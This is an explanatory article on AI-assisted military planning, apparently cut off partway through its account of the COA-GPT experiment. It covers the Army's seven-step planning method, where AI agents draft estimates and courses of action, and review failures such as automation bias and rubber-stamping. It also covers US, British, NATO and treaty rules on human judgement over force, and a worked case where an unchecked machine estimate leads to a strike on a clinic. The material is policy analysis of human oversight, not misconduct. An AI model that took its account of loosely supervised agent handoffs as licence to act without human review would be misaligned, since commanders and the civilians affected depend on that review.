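# Human-in-the-loop workflows in AI-assisted military strategic planning

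## How a military staff makes a plan, and where people and AI tools take part

In AI-assisted military planning, software helps officers analyse a mission, draft possible plans, test them in simulated battles and write orders. This software is a type of decision-support system, which offers information or recommendations that a person may accept or reject. The workflow has a human in the loop if it cannot continue until a person acts, for instance until a commander approves the plan.

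Armed forces have used computers in planning for decades. The current interest comes from large language models (LLMs), AI models trained on text that answer written requests. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) reports that the US Army and private companies have tried generative AI in planning events and command exercises for several years. Speed is a large part of the attraction. The US Army's *Staff Processes in LSCO Part III*, an article on planning for large-scale combat operations, describes a scenario in which an American division faces an enemy with a smaller and more agile staff. The public evidence is largely American because the United States publishes its planning manuals and many of its trials. Most of this evidence concerns battles and campaigns rather than national strategy.

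### Who plans, and at what level

Strategic planning sets a country's aims in a war and the means it will commit. Roosevelt and Churchill planned at this level when they chose to defeat Germany before Japan. Operational planning arranges battles and movements so that together they serve the strategic aim. The Allies did this when they planned to land in Normandy and take the port of Cherbourg, through which they hoped to supply the armies that followed. Tactical planning sets out how a unit will win a particular fight. The 101st Airborne Division's plan to seize the causeways behind Utah Beach was tactical.

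*Operational Art In The Digital Age* (Hochfellner, 2026) describes the operational level as an interface that turns strategic objectives into tactical action. Planning at this level is difficult because efforts compete. Reinforcing one advance may succeed locally but exhaust the force elsewhere, while waiting preserves strength but gives up the initiative. A tool that scored each battle separately would miss that trade-off, which is one reason to be careful about applying results from tactical trials to campaigns.

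Commanders at every level make the decisions and remain responsible for the results, even when they delegate authority to others. The chief of staff runs the headquarters, sets the timetable and checks that the staff sections' work fits together. Each staff officer covers a field such as intelligence, operations, logistics or communications. Staff officers advise and draft, and each section keeps a running estimate, which is a regularly updated account of the situation in its field and what that field can support.

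### The seven steps of the Army's method

The US Army plans with the Military Decision-Making Process (MDMP), a seven-step method that begins when a staff receives a mission and ends with a written order. The manuals for this process are FM 6-0, *Commander and Staff Organization and Operations*, and FM 5-0, which covers planning and writing orders. The U.S. Army's *New and updated field manuals aid commanders, staffs* introduced both manuals to planners together. Suppose a corps orders one of its divisions to seize a river crossing, and the attack must begin in 48 hours.

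The first step is receipt of mission. The chief of staff alerts the planners, the sections update their running estimates, and the commander gives initial guidance, especially on how to use the time. Army doctrine's rule of thumb is that a headquarters keeps at most a third of the available time for itself and leaves the rest to its subordinate units. The division therefore has 16 hours for all seven steps. It sends its brigades a warning order at once so they can start preparing.

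In mission analysis, the staff works out what the corps is asking the division to do. Some tasks are written in the corps order ("seize the crossing"), and others are implied, such as clearing mines from the approach road. Officers separate facts from assumptions and list the limits on what the division may do. Meanwhile, the intelligence section studies terrain, weather and the enemy, and predicts what the enemy is likely to do. The commander then approves a mission statement and issues the commander's intent, a short statement of the operation's purpose and intended end state.

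The staff then develops courses of action (COAs). A COA is a candidate plan for accomplishing a mission, detailed enough to compare with others. In one COA, the division might cross quickly at the damaged main bridge; in another, it might cross upstream behind a long artillery bombardment. To pass the screening tests set by doctrine, a COA must be feasible, acceptable, suitable to the mission, complete, and different in substance from the other candidates. The last test matters a good deal when software can produce ten variations of the same idea.

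To see what each option requires, the staff compares the strength of the two sides. Gallitelli (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, sets out a formula by the military analyst Trevor Dupuy:

P = S × V × CEV

Here P is combat power, S is the strength of the force, V covers environmental and operational conditions, and CEV is a "combat effectiveness value" for leadership, morale, training and similar qualities. If two forces have the same S and V, but one has a CEV of 1.2 and the other of 1.0, the first has 20 per cent more combat power. Dupuy's method calculates the CEV by comparing the actual result of a battle with the result that the other factors would predict. The planner has to assume the CEV for a future battle, so it is a judgement about people even when software fills it in. Mathematicians in South Africa have also disputed the formula.

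In the fourth step, COA analysis, the staff war-games each COA, playing it through against a thinking or simulated enemy to find its weaknesses. The two sides take turns in a sequence of action, reaction and counteraction, usually with an intelligence officer playing the enemy. If the engineers put up a pontoon bridge at dawn, the enemy shells it, and the division must respond. Gallitelli draws on Carl von Clausewitz, the nineteenth-century Prussian theorist of war, to explain why this exchange is so hard to forecast. Each side's actions change what the other does, so nobody can predict the outcome from the starting positions. War-gaming also identifies decision points, which are moments in the battle when the commander will have to choose, and the information needed for each choice.

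In COA comparison, the staff weighs the remaining candidates, often in a table of scores. For example, the fast crossing might earn 3 points for speed and 1 for protecting the troops, while the upstream crossing earns 1 and 3. The fast crossing wins 7 to 5 if speed counts double but loses by the same margin if protection does, so whoever sets the weights nearly makes the decision. The weights are also easy to get wrong. A 2016 change to the U.S. Army's *Commander and Staff Organization and Operations* (2014) corrected errors in the manual's instructions for weighting.

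Faults in the inputs also carry over into the scores. Gallitelli gives the example of Vietnam, where the Pentagon under Robert McNamara tracked progress by counting enemy dead. Units inflated the counts to please their superiors, and even accurate counts would not have measured the enemy's determination. The historian Douglas Kinnard later found that only 2 per cent of American commanders considered the count an effective measure. Gallitelli objects only to treating numbers as sufficient, and cites work on 752 battles in which force ratios helped to explain results.

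At COA approval, the staff briefs its recommendation and the commander chooses. The commander may also alter a COA, combine two, or reject them all and send the staff back. During orders production, the staff turns the chosen COA into an operation order, with annexes on subjects such as fires, engineers and supply. The sections check the annexes against one another before the commander releases the order. A commander who is short of time may abbreviate the planning process, most drastically by directing the staff to develop only the commander's own COA.

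### What AI tools can draft

An LLM learns from a very large body of text to predict what comes next, and it answers a request by generating a likely continuation, one fragment at a time. It can produce a well-formed order in seconds, but the order may include a bridge that does not exist, described as fluently as everything else. An AI agent is an LLM with a role, sources and tools that let it carry out a series of tasks. For example, an agent acting as intelligence officer might search a file of reports, call a terrain calculator, write an enemy estimate and pass it to a second agent that drafts COAs.

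*Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026) contrasts older, rule-based planning software, whose explicit rules an officer can inspect, with deep-learning systems that go straight from raw data to an output and are hard to explain. The researchers, based in South Korea, would combine the two in their design to keep some of the older software's transparency.

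The table lists what a machine could draft at each step alongside the work people do. Names in brackets are those used in the joint planning process, the equivalent method for headquarters that command several services, where they differ.

| Step | What it produces | What AI tools can draft | Who checks the draft | What the commander decides |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Receipt of mission (planning initiation) | Timetable, first warning order | Summary of the higher order, timetable, warning order | Chief of staff, operations officer | Use of the time, initial guidance |
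| Mission analysis | Task list, enemy and terrain assessment, mission statement | Task lists, running estimates, intelligence products, briefing | Intelligence officer for the enemy, each section for its own estimate | Mission statement, intent, planning guidance |
| COA development | Several distinct COAs with sketches | COA texts, sketches, allocation of units | Planners, with engineers, logisticians and other specialists | Which COAs go on to the war-game |
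| COA analysis by war-gaming | Tested COAs, decision points | Enemy moves, simulated results, record of the game | Chief of staff, intelligence and operations officers | Usually nothing formal; may alter or drop a COA |
| COA comparison | Scores and a staff recommendation | Advantages and drawbacks, a first set of scores | Chief of staff, heads of sections | Nothing yet, if the criteria are already settled |
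| COA approval | One approved COA, final guidance | Decision briefing, next warning order | Chief of staff | Whether to choose, change or reject |
| Orders production (plan or order development) | Operation order and annexes | Text of the order, search for contradictions between annexes | Each section for its annex, operations officer for the whole | Whether to release the order |

In the machine drafts column, some rows have more public evidence than others. Mission analysis has drawn particular attention. Small Wars Journal's *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment at the Army's Command and General Staff College that set a staff of 14 students against two students with AI agents, which produced running estimates and intelligence products. War on the Rocks, an American defence publication, reported a lesson from the Marine Corps' equivalent college that LLMs are most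 obviously useful for divergent thinking, the widening of a set of ideas before planners narrow it, and that planners do this most recognisably in mission analysis. Both accounts come from classrooms. Designs such as the South Korean one cover the whole chain from intelligence to decision, but Park and colleagues themselves note that few technical details and evaluations of complete systems are public.

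### How a theatre plan reaches the Secretary of Defense

The joint planning process follows the same sequence as the MDMP but usually takes longer and involves more parties. Its main manual is JP 5-0, *Joint Planning*, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publications Planning Series* describes as the keystone document for joint planning. According to the same page, all joint doctrine is official advice, and the commander's judgement is paramount in all situations. Doctrine therefore does not oblige a commander to accept the recommendation at the end of the process, whether a person or an AI tool drafted it.

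The largest of these plans belong to combatant commanders, the senior officers who each command US forces in a region, such as the Pacific, or for a function, such as transport. The U.S. Army War College's *AY27 Campaign Planning Handbook* (2026) is a primer for officers who develop theatre strategies and campaign plans at this level, and it defers to joint and service doctrine. Planning at this level ranges from strategic to operational.

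A theatre plan starts with guidance from the President and the Secretary of Defense (since September 2025 also called the Secretary of War) on which contingencies to plan for. The Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who advises them but commands no forces, turns that guidance into planning tasks for the combatant commanders. A commander's staff then carries out mission analysis and begins to form options.

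The plan then goes through meetings that joint doctrine calls in-progress reviews, where the combatant commander or a representative discusses it with the Secretary or the Secretary's designee. Early reviews cover the mission, the assumptions and the range of options. For example, assuming that an ally will open its airfields is a political judgement, and civilian leaders can reject it before the staff does a year's work based on it. Later reviews cover the chosen concept and then the finished plan. The number of meetings depends on the plan's importance and the time available.

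Meanwhile, the Joint Staff sends the draft to the services, other combatant commands and defence agencies. They check whether it would achieve the mission, whether the forces and transport exist, whether the costs are acceptable, and whether the plan is complete and consistent with doctrine. The Secretary or the designated official approves the plans that civilian guidance reserves for that level, and combatant commanders approve lesser ones. Carrying out an approved plan requires a separate order on the authority of the President or the Secretary. US policy and the law of war add further requirements once a plan leads to the use of force.

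Each review gives a person a chance to reject the plan, and tactical planning rarely offers so many chances. Each review also further separates the person who approves the plan from the material it is based on. By the time a Secretary sees a two-page account of a concept, dozens of officers, and now perhaps several AI agents, have summarised one another's summaries. Software can at least keep track of the versions. AFCEA, a defence communications association, describes Joint Planning Services, a web application in which strategic and operational planners create, revise and brief a plan in one place instead of piecing it together from several programs.

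### Where people stand in the workflow

In a handoff, one person or AI agent passes a product to the next stage of planning, along with any errors in it. Park and colleagues point out that if the intelligence section misjudges the terrain or the enemy's capabilities, its prediction of enemy COAs suffers, and so does every manoeuvre plan that relies on it. An officer who receives a neat enemy estimate at step three may be unable to tell which of its statements were guesses at step two.

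A feedback cycle is one round in which a person comments on a machine's draft and the machine revises it. A planner might reply to a draft COA, "Keep the reserve on the near bank until the second bridge is up," and get a new version. The comment shapes the plan, but it fixes only the problems the planner noticed.

An approval point is a stage that a plan cannot pass until a named person makes a decision. The clearest examples in the military decision-making process (MDMP) are approving the mission statement, choosing a course of action (COA) and releasing the order. Approval points put a human in the loop. A human is on the loop when the process continues unless a supervisor stops it. For example, software might recalculate fuel needs every hour and send the figures to the planners while a logistics officer watches and can intervene.

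One headquarters can easily have both arrangements at once. If agents pass estimates, COAs and war-game results to each other under loose supervision, and a commander approves the order at the end, the headquarters can truthfully say that it keeps a human in the loop. But by the time the commander is involved, the software has already framed the problem and discarded most of the alternatives. "Human in the loop" describes only the last step here, so anyone judging the workflow also needs to know what happens at the handoffs.

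### How review goes wrong

Automation bias means following a machine's wrong advice, or missing a problem because the machine raised no alert. At the river, for example, the operations officer accepts a planning tool's recommendation to use the main bridge, although the engineers' figures show that it cannot carry tanks. Or nobody checks the fuel because the tool gives no warning about it. In experiments, the frequency of such errors varies by task. Hochfellner wants officers to practise with AI in simulated planning exercises that include compulsory periods of reflection, partly to counter this bias.

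The opposite failure is algorithm aversion, which means rejecting a machine's correct advice. A logistics officer who saw the tool get the weather wrong yesterday might dismiss its correct warning that ammunition will run out on the third day. Training that teaches staff only to distrust the tool will make this more common, so a low acceptance rate does not prove that they are judging its advice well.

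Anchoring means staying close to the first answer seen, even after reasons against it appear. For example, the first draft of a plan might put the main attack at a bridge. When a minefield is then reported on the approach, the staff shifts the route by two kilometres without reconsidering whether to cross upstream. People also anchor on a colleague's draft, but an AI tool can supply the first draft before anyone in the room has formed a view.

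Rubber-stamping is approving machine output without an examination that could have led to rejection. A commander who receives a 60-page order ten minutes before the deadline, leafs through it and approves it has rubber-stamped it, even if the order is excellent. Rubber-stamping can go unnoticed for a long time if the outcomes are good.

### What an approval needs besides a signature

A signature makes a person responsible for the order, which gives them a reason to be careful, and it shows the brigades which version is in force. But it is weak evidence that anyone weighed the plan. Under Army practice, an authorised representative may sign an order "for the commander", so signing the order and weighing the plan can be separate acts.

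Even with human staffs, commanders never checked every line of a long order. They trusted the people who wrote it, and they had good reason to. An engineer officer had worked out the bridging annex, could explain it, and knew the commander might ask. If an AI agent drafts the annex and the engineer officer merely forwards it, the commander still trusts the annex, but nobody has done the checking that justified that trust. The approver therefore depends on the reviewers below, and all of them need roughly the same things.

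Review takes time in proportion to the material. A tool might save six of the division's 16 hours by speeding up drafting. If the staff spends those hours generating more courses of action, it has less time to examine each one, so the faster drafting makes the review worse.

Commanders need to know the sources and assumptions behind a recommendation, what the tool could not find out, and which alternatives were dropped. A commander who sees only the winning score cannot tell whether the result depended on a weight that somebody changed.

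Competence is harder to supply at short notice. Someone who has never done a mission analysis by hand is unlikely to notice that the mine-clearing task is missing, because nothing on the page points to the omission. Hochfellner argues that training in operational art, the skill of designing campaigns, does not yet systematically build competence with AI. An approver needs to understand both war and how the tool tends to fail.

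Finally, the approver must be able to refuse a plan in practice as well as under doctrine. Suppose the division's brigades need the order at six in the evening and the staff presents its only finished plan at a quarter to six. If the commander rejects it, the brigades have no plan. A second usable COA, or an earlier review that leaves time to start again, would make refusal a realistic choice.

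## What policy and law require a human to decide

The approval points in the river-crossing example come from Army doctrine, which a headquarters can depart from. Binding requirements come from presidential memoranda, Pentagon directives, statutes and treaties. Most of these rules concern the use of force at any level of command, and few of their drafters had planning software in mind.

### Directive 3000.09 and "appropriate levels of human judgment"

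The main American rule on autonomy in weapons is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It binds the whole department, including the armed services and the combatant commands. Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic points out that it does not cover the CIA, which has played an active part in armed drone operations abroad.

The directive requires developers to design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The phrase dates from the first version, in 2012. The think tank CNAS (2023) noted that the Pentagon left it unchanged in the 2023 revision, and that it was central to the American position in UN talks on autonomous weapons. Liang (2026) writes in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the standard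 has never been clearly defined.

Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, quoted in *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), reads the directive as requiring people to be involved broadly in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, but not to control it by hand. An officer might assess an area, decide to send a weapon there, and then leave it to operate by itself. In that case, the human judgement the directive protects may happen hours before the shot, while the staff is still planning. This fits the directive's requirement that senior officials verify, before a new weapon enters development, that its design leaves room for human judgement in the "planning and employment processes" its developers envisage.

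The directive sorts weapons by what the operator does. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention. It is operator-supervised if the operator can step in and stop it. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, matches semi-autonomous weapons to a human in the loop and operator-supervised ones to a human on the loop. An operator may select a group of targets, but it must be a particular group, such as "that column of tanks" rather than "any tank of this model."

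Most autonomous weapons need approval twice, before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, as are some defensive systems, such as operator-supervised systems that shoot down missiles aimed at a base or a crewed ship. The Deputy Secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The defence authorization act for fiscal 2026 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of each waiver within 30 days and give its reasons in an unclassified document, as Basumallik and colleagues explain.

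All of these officials approve a type of weapon. None of them approves a plan or a particular strike.

### Whether planning software falls under the directive

The directive excludes autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". On an ordinary reading, this exclusion applies to a program that drafts courses of action for an officer, because the program cannot fire a weapon.

It is less clear whether the directive covers software that deals with targets. Its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes systems that find potential targets, alert an operator to them and rank the ones selected, as long as the operator decides what to engage. The directive also takes its definition of "weapon system" from the Pentagon's dictionary of military terms, which includes a weapon's related equipment. A program that ranks targets only for briefing slides would therefore not fall under the directive,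 but the same program might if a headquarters added a data link to a missile battery.

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande, argues that officials still read the directive as a rule about drones and munitions, although the software that directs them increasingly makes the most important decision. Bondar and Mande would extend the definition to any software agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. That would cover a program that assigns drones to targets and launches them, but not most planning tools, because an officer decides whether a tool's recommendation leads to an attack.

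The House Armed Services Committee's proposed *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* goes further. It would require the Pentagon to set rules for AI systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence operational decisions" on the use of force. The rules would have to cover approval, testing, human involvement and auditability. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that the regulated uses would include operational planning and target development. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told the magazine that this would be a big change. Clark thinks that a conventional planning group has built-in checks because it brings together many people with different expertise, but that nobody can easily reconstruct how an AI tool reached its answer.

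Lawmakers' proposal to add planning software to the directive is good evidence that the directive does not already cover it.

The Senate committee's version, which Liang describes, focuses more on weapons. It would write the directive's review process into law and require systems to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that this version would also bar the military from using AI to plan attacks without human judgement. Neither version is law. NOTUS also reports that a Pentagon official said a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, but that assurance leaves the department free to decide which decisions are critical.

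### The 2026 order to revise it

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 by 3 September and to review it every year after that. The order is part of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which covers AI throughout the armed forces and intelligence agencies. The update was still pending when Tan wrote in late July, so the provisions above come from the 2023 version, which may since have been replaced.

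DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) describes a letter from Senator Ruben Gallego, a Marine Corps veteran, who doubted that the Pentagon could analyse the risks to its own troops and to allies within the planned timetable. Gallego also asked how the revised policy would guard against the risks of acting on targeting recommendations from decision-support systems. The House proposal would address a similar concern.

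The memorandum itself applies to planning software, because it covers every AI technology that the national security agencies adopt. These technologies must be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. A human on the loop fits that definition, so a headquarters could comply without anyone approving one AI agent's estimate before the next agent used it. The memorandum also makes commanders accountable, but that clause concerns civil liberties, ideological bias and unlawful surveillance, not the quality of a plan.

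The memorandum called for a policy on governing AI in national security systems and for a classified annex, both within 90 days. Either could contain more detailed requirements, including approval points, that the public cannot see.

### The Pentagon's AI strategy and its terms for suppliers

Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth issued the department's AI strategy on 9 January 2026. It binds the department's organisations and, through contracts, its suppliers. The strategy covers planning software, and one of its leading projects, Agent Network, develops AI agents to support decisions from campaign planning through to strikes. But its emphasis is mainly on fielding such software quickly. Basumallik and colleagues quote its position that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is the degree to which an AI system does what its makers and users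 intend.

Hegseth also ordered that suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models. Such a clause leaves requirements for human approval to the law and the government's own policies, and a company cannot use its contract to require more.

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, included in its terms a safeguard against using them in fully autonomous weapons. Early in 2026 it rejected changes that would have removed the safeguard, and the Pentagon then took what Liang calls "unprecedented coercive actions" against the company. The part of the dispute that dealt with human approval was about weapons that attack without a person's decision. An officer who used the model to draft a plan and then decided whether to adopt it would not have breached the safeguard.

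The June memorandum settled the matter of principle in the government's favour, at least for new contracts. Agencies must ensure that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system on which the armed forces depend. They must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, subject to waivers of up to a year. There is a serious argument for this, since a supplier that can switch off a planning tool in the middle of a campaign has a power over military operations that no voter or commander gave it. The drawback is that human approval now depends more heavily on rules the government writes for itself and can rewrite, as it was doing with Directive 3000.09 that same summer.

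### Nuclear weapons

In section 1638 of the defence authorization act for fiscal 2025, Congress made it US policy that the use of AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle of "requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" to employ nuclear weapons. "Positive" means that a person has to act before a weapon launches, not merely fail to object, so the principle calls for a human in the loop in the strict sense at the highest strategic level.

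The statute concerns the execution of the President's decision. It does not mention the work that leads up to it, such as assessing a missile warning or drafting a list of strike options, which is where planning software would be used. The Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review was broader, promising a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" the President's decisions. In 2024, a framework that accompanied that administration's National Security Memorandum-25 prohibited agencies from using AI to remove that human. NSPM-11 rescinded the memorandum "and associated guidance", which presumably includes the framework. If so, one of the policies that protected the human role in informing the President's decisions is no longer in force.

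The Senate's bill for fiscal 2027 would go beyond a statement of policy and forbid using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The committee did not adopt a separate proposal by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand to ban AI from nuclear targeting, so AI could still propose targets under the bill as long as a person decided whether to strike.

### Britain and NATO

The British Ministry of Defence's main policy on AI, Joint Service Publication 936, covers AI throughout defence, so it applies to a tool that drafts courses of action even if the tool isn't connected to a weapon. Major defence organisations must also appoint a senior officer responsible for their use of AI. The standard for human involvement is "appropriate human oversight", according to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site. A related British policy paper, *Ambitious, safe, responsible*, refers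 to "meaningful human control" achieved through human involvement that suits the context.

NATO's principles for the responsible use of AI, like the British policy, apply more widely than the American directive but impose looser duties. They call for appropriate judgement and care, and for clear human responsibility. A British staff officer who uses a planning tool is subject to the British policy, but "oversight" could mean reading every line of a draft or glancing at a dashboard. The American directive does not cover the planning tool, but it is far more exact about who must approve what for the weapons it does cover.

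### International law and political commitments

The law of war applies directly to planners. Under Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, "those who plan or decide upon an attack" must do everything feasible to verify that the targets are military objectives. They must also take feasible precautions to spare civilians, and refrain from an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. Britain is a party to the protocol. The United States never ratified it but accepts similar duties. Under the Pentagon's law of war manual, the rules on attacks impose obligations on people, not weapons.

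A planner cannot hand this duty to software, whatever the software's legal category. If an AI tool places a warehouse on a target list, the officers who plan the attack and the commander who approves it must still do what is feasible to find out what the warehouse holds. The treaty does not define what is feasible when a tool has produced several hundred targets overnight and the staff has six analysts. Commanders chose the size of the list and the number of analysts, so they should not be able to use the resulting shortage of time as an excuse, though lawyers could dispute this.

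The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023 and more than 50 states have endorsed, is not legally binding. It is still the most directly relevant text for this subject because it covers decision-support systems and names automation bias. It says states should train the people who use or approve the use of these systems to understand their limits, so that they can make informed judgements and reduce the risk of that bias. The declaration thus concerns the approver's competence as well as presence, but it prescribes no syllabus or test. The February 2023 version also contained a commitment to human control over the use of nuclear weapons, which the United States dropped from the final text that November.

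At the UN, a Group of Governmental Experts has worked on a draft text about lethal autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The versions discussed in 2025 define such a system as a combination of weapons and technology that can select and engage a target without human intervention. They would require states to maintain "context-appropriate human judgement and control". In September 2025, forty-two states declared themselves ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft. The group works by consensus, and the draft is not binding. Software that only writes plans would fall outside the draft's definition, much as it falls outside Directive 3000.09.

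The United States and China have made their commitments to human control through statements. In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House included this in its published account of the meeting. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen two years later, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America (November 2026), in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, reported that the written statements released after the talks did not mention this agreement.

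The Shenzhen agreement, read literally, is the broadest commitment, because "military decisions" would include the choice of a course of action, a supply schedule and a theatre plan. But without a text, readers cannot tell whether "involved" means that a person approves each decision, supervises the system or only switches it on.

### One theatre plan, from draft to strike

Suppose a US combatant command has to plan the defence of an allied group of islands. AI agents draft the enemy estimate and a dozen courses of action. A year later the enemy attacks, and the command puts the plan into effect. One of the plan's targets is a depot that the enemy estimate described as a missile store. The command intends to hit it with a semi-autonomous missile. The table lists the decisions in order.

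| Decision | Who makes it | Where the requirement comes from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Issue guidance to plan for this contingency | The Secretary, with the President's approval | Law: Title 10 of the US Code |
| Accept the agents' enemy estimate before other agents use it | An intelligence officer, if the headquarters has assigned one | Local practice |
| Approve the mission statement and intent | The combatant commander | Doctrine |
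| Discard nine of the twelve draft COAs | Planners, or the software | Doctrine for the screening tests, local practice for who applies them |
| Choose a COA | The combatant commander | Doctrine |
| Check the plan against the law of war | The command's legal advisers | Policy: the Pentagon's law-of-war directive |
| Approve the finished plan | The Secretary or a designated official | Policy: civilian planning guidance |
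| Order the operation to begin | The President or the Secretary | Law: the chain of command in Title 10 |
| Put the depot on the target list | Targeting officers, then the commander | Doctrine for the procedure, local practice for the time spent on each target |
| Approve the strike on the depot | The officer to whom the rules of engagement give that authority | Policy for who approves, law of war for what they must verify |
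| Select the depot as the missile's target | The operator | Policy: Directive 3000.09 |

The formal requirements mostly apply at the start of the process, with the planning guidance, and at the end, when the commander chooses a course of action. The agents do most of their work between those two points, where the headquarters largely decides for itself whether anyone has to review it.

Suppose the agents took the depot's description from photographs two years old, and the enemy has since moved the missiles out and turned half the building into a clinic. An intelligence officer who had to sign the estimate might have asked for the date of the photographs. Without that check, the description passes into the COA, the plan and the target list. The commander chooses between COAs that all treat the depot as a missile store. The lawyers assess it as a missile store, which is a lawful target, and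 the Secretary reads about the islands rather than individual buildings. The officer who approves the strike is the first person whom the law clearly obliges to verify what the building is, and may have only minutes to do so because the operation is already under way.

The command could prevent this with a standing order that an officer must sign every machine-drafted estimate before another agent may use it. No rule above requires such an order, and the next commander could cancel it.

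## COA-GPT: a commander's comments revise a machine's plan

COA-GPT is an experimental planning system from the US Army Research Laboratory. An LLM drafts courses of action (COAs), a commander corrects them in ordinary English, and the LLM redrafts until the commander approves one. Goecks and Waytowich (2024) published both the instructions they gave the model and the comments they used to correct it, so outsiders can check how much the comments contributed. The evidence comes from a tactical mission for one battalion-sized task force, which does not resemble a campaign.

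### From mission data to an approved plan

The staff first enters the objective, a description of the terrain, and a list of every friendly and enemy unit with its type and position. The staff can also add a satellite image with the forces drawn on it. Goecks and Waytowich put the information the model needed into the prompt, the text an LLM receives before it answers, rather than retraining a model on military data. The prompt covered the model's role as a commander's assistant, the commands it could give to units, a template for the answer, and some doctrine.

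The doctrine consisted of a few sentences naming the forms of manoeuvre, such as envelopment and frontal attack, and the main offensive and defensive tasks. Later teams could supply much more. An account in Small Wars Journal (2026) describes one team that chose a model that could process a million tokens (fragments of text) at once, so that it could use doctrinal publications, orders and scenario data together.

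The LLM returns several COAs, each with a name, a short explanation and one command for every friendly unit. The system draws each COA on a map, with arrows for movements and attacks. In the explanation, the LLM has to argue that the COA passes most of doctrine's screening tests. Because the same LLM also drafted the plan, a staff would be unwise to accept this argument in place of their own screening.

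The commander picks a COA and types comments, and the LLM revises it. The commander can repeat this as many times as they want. After the commander approves the final version, the system simulates it several times and reports a score and the losses on both sides.

The experiment used a narrower version of this workflow. The printed request is for a single COA, and Goecks and Waytowich mention offering commanders several options as a possible adaptation, so the study did not test the choice between plans. The LLM also had only two commands. It could send a unit to a point on the map, fighting any enemy on the way, or send it to attack a particular enemy unit. Neither command includes a time or a condition, so a commander could not, for example, have the plan hold a reserve back until the second bridge was safe.

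### Simulation after approval

COA-GPT runs its simulation after the commander approves a plan, a sequence Gallitelli also notes in a critique of the system. The MDMP puts the war-game before approval, as the Center for Army Lessons Learned describes in *Military Decisionmaking Process*, its handbook for Army staffs.

The commander therefore approves a plan before seeing its simulated casualties. This matters especially for COA-GPT because heavy friendly losses were its main weakness in testing. The commander can still withdraw approval after seeing the figures, and in a laboratory "approval" may only mean that the editing is finished. But in a headquarters, approval starts the writing of orders, and subordinate units begin to prepare for the chosen COA, so a bad simulation result is much harder to act on by then.

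The order may only reflect how the experiment was set up. Elsewhere in the paper, Goecks and Waytowich argue for analysing COAs while the staff is still developing them and for connecting the system to war-gaming simulators. They could presumably have simulated each draft before showing it to anyone.

Even then, the simulation would not have been a war game in the MDMP's sense, because neither side reacted to the other's plan. Enemy ground units moved to fixed positions at three crossings and fired at whatever came into range, while an enemy aviation unit flew a fixed patrol. Friendly units followed their opening commands to the end. In November 2025, by contrast, students at the Command and General Staff College checked an AI agent's predictions of how the enemy would react, according to the U.S. Army's *US Army Command and General Staff College leads AI integration*.

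A newer Army prototype, described in *AGAMOTTO* (Corbett, 2026), simulates a mission before it begins, when the leader can still change the plan. It is designed for leaders of small units, who have little help with planning beyond their own subordinates. The leader plots a route on the Tactical Assault Kit, a map application that US forces already use, and a simulator runs the mission. In early tests, a simulated squad followed its route through a digital copy of Razish, a mock village at the Army's training centre at Fort Irwin, California.

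A squad in the simulator cannot send two soldiers ahead to check the road or put up a drone, as a real squad might. For now, the tool might be more useful to a leader for estimating how long a move will take than for forecasting the fight. Corbett wants it to show its predictions as a range of outcomes, and notes that the Army's command systems have no effective way to display one. A study is planned on how much of its users' time and attention the tool takes up.

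### The TigerClaw experiment

Goecks and Waytowich tested COA-GPT in a modified version of StarCraft II, a commercial strategy game. In the scenario, Operation TigerClaw, a US task force has to cross the Thar Thar Wadi, destroy the enemy and seize an objective on the far side. There are four bridges across the wadi. The task force has 16 units, including nine tank units, and faces 17 enemy units. The game's siege tanks, with adjusted speed, range and damage, stood in for M1A2 Abrams tanks.

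The LLMs were two versions of GPT-4, one that accepted only text and one that also accepted images, so the results are now dated. The game supplied the exact position of every enemy unit, which is information no real staff has.

The scoring rule was simple. The force gained 10 points for each unit that advanced over a bridge and for each enemy unit it destroyed. It lost 10 points for each unit that retreated over a bridge it had already crossed and for each unit destroyed. Suppose 12 units cross, one of them retreats, and the force destroys 11 enemy units and loses five of its own:

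(12 × 10) + (11 × 10) − (1 × 10) − (5 × 10) = 170

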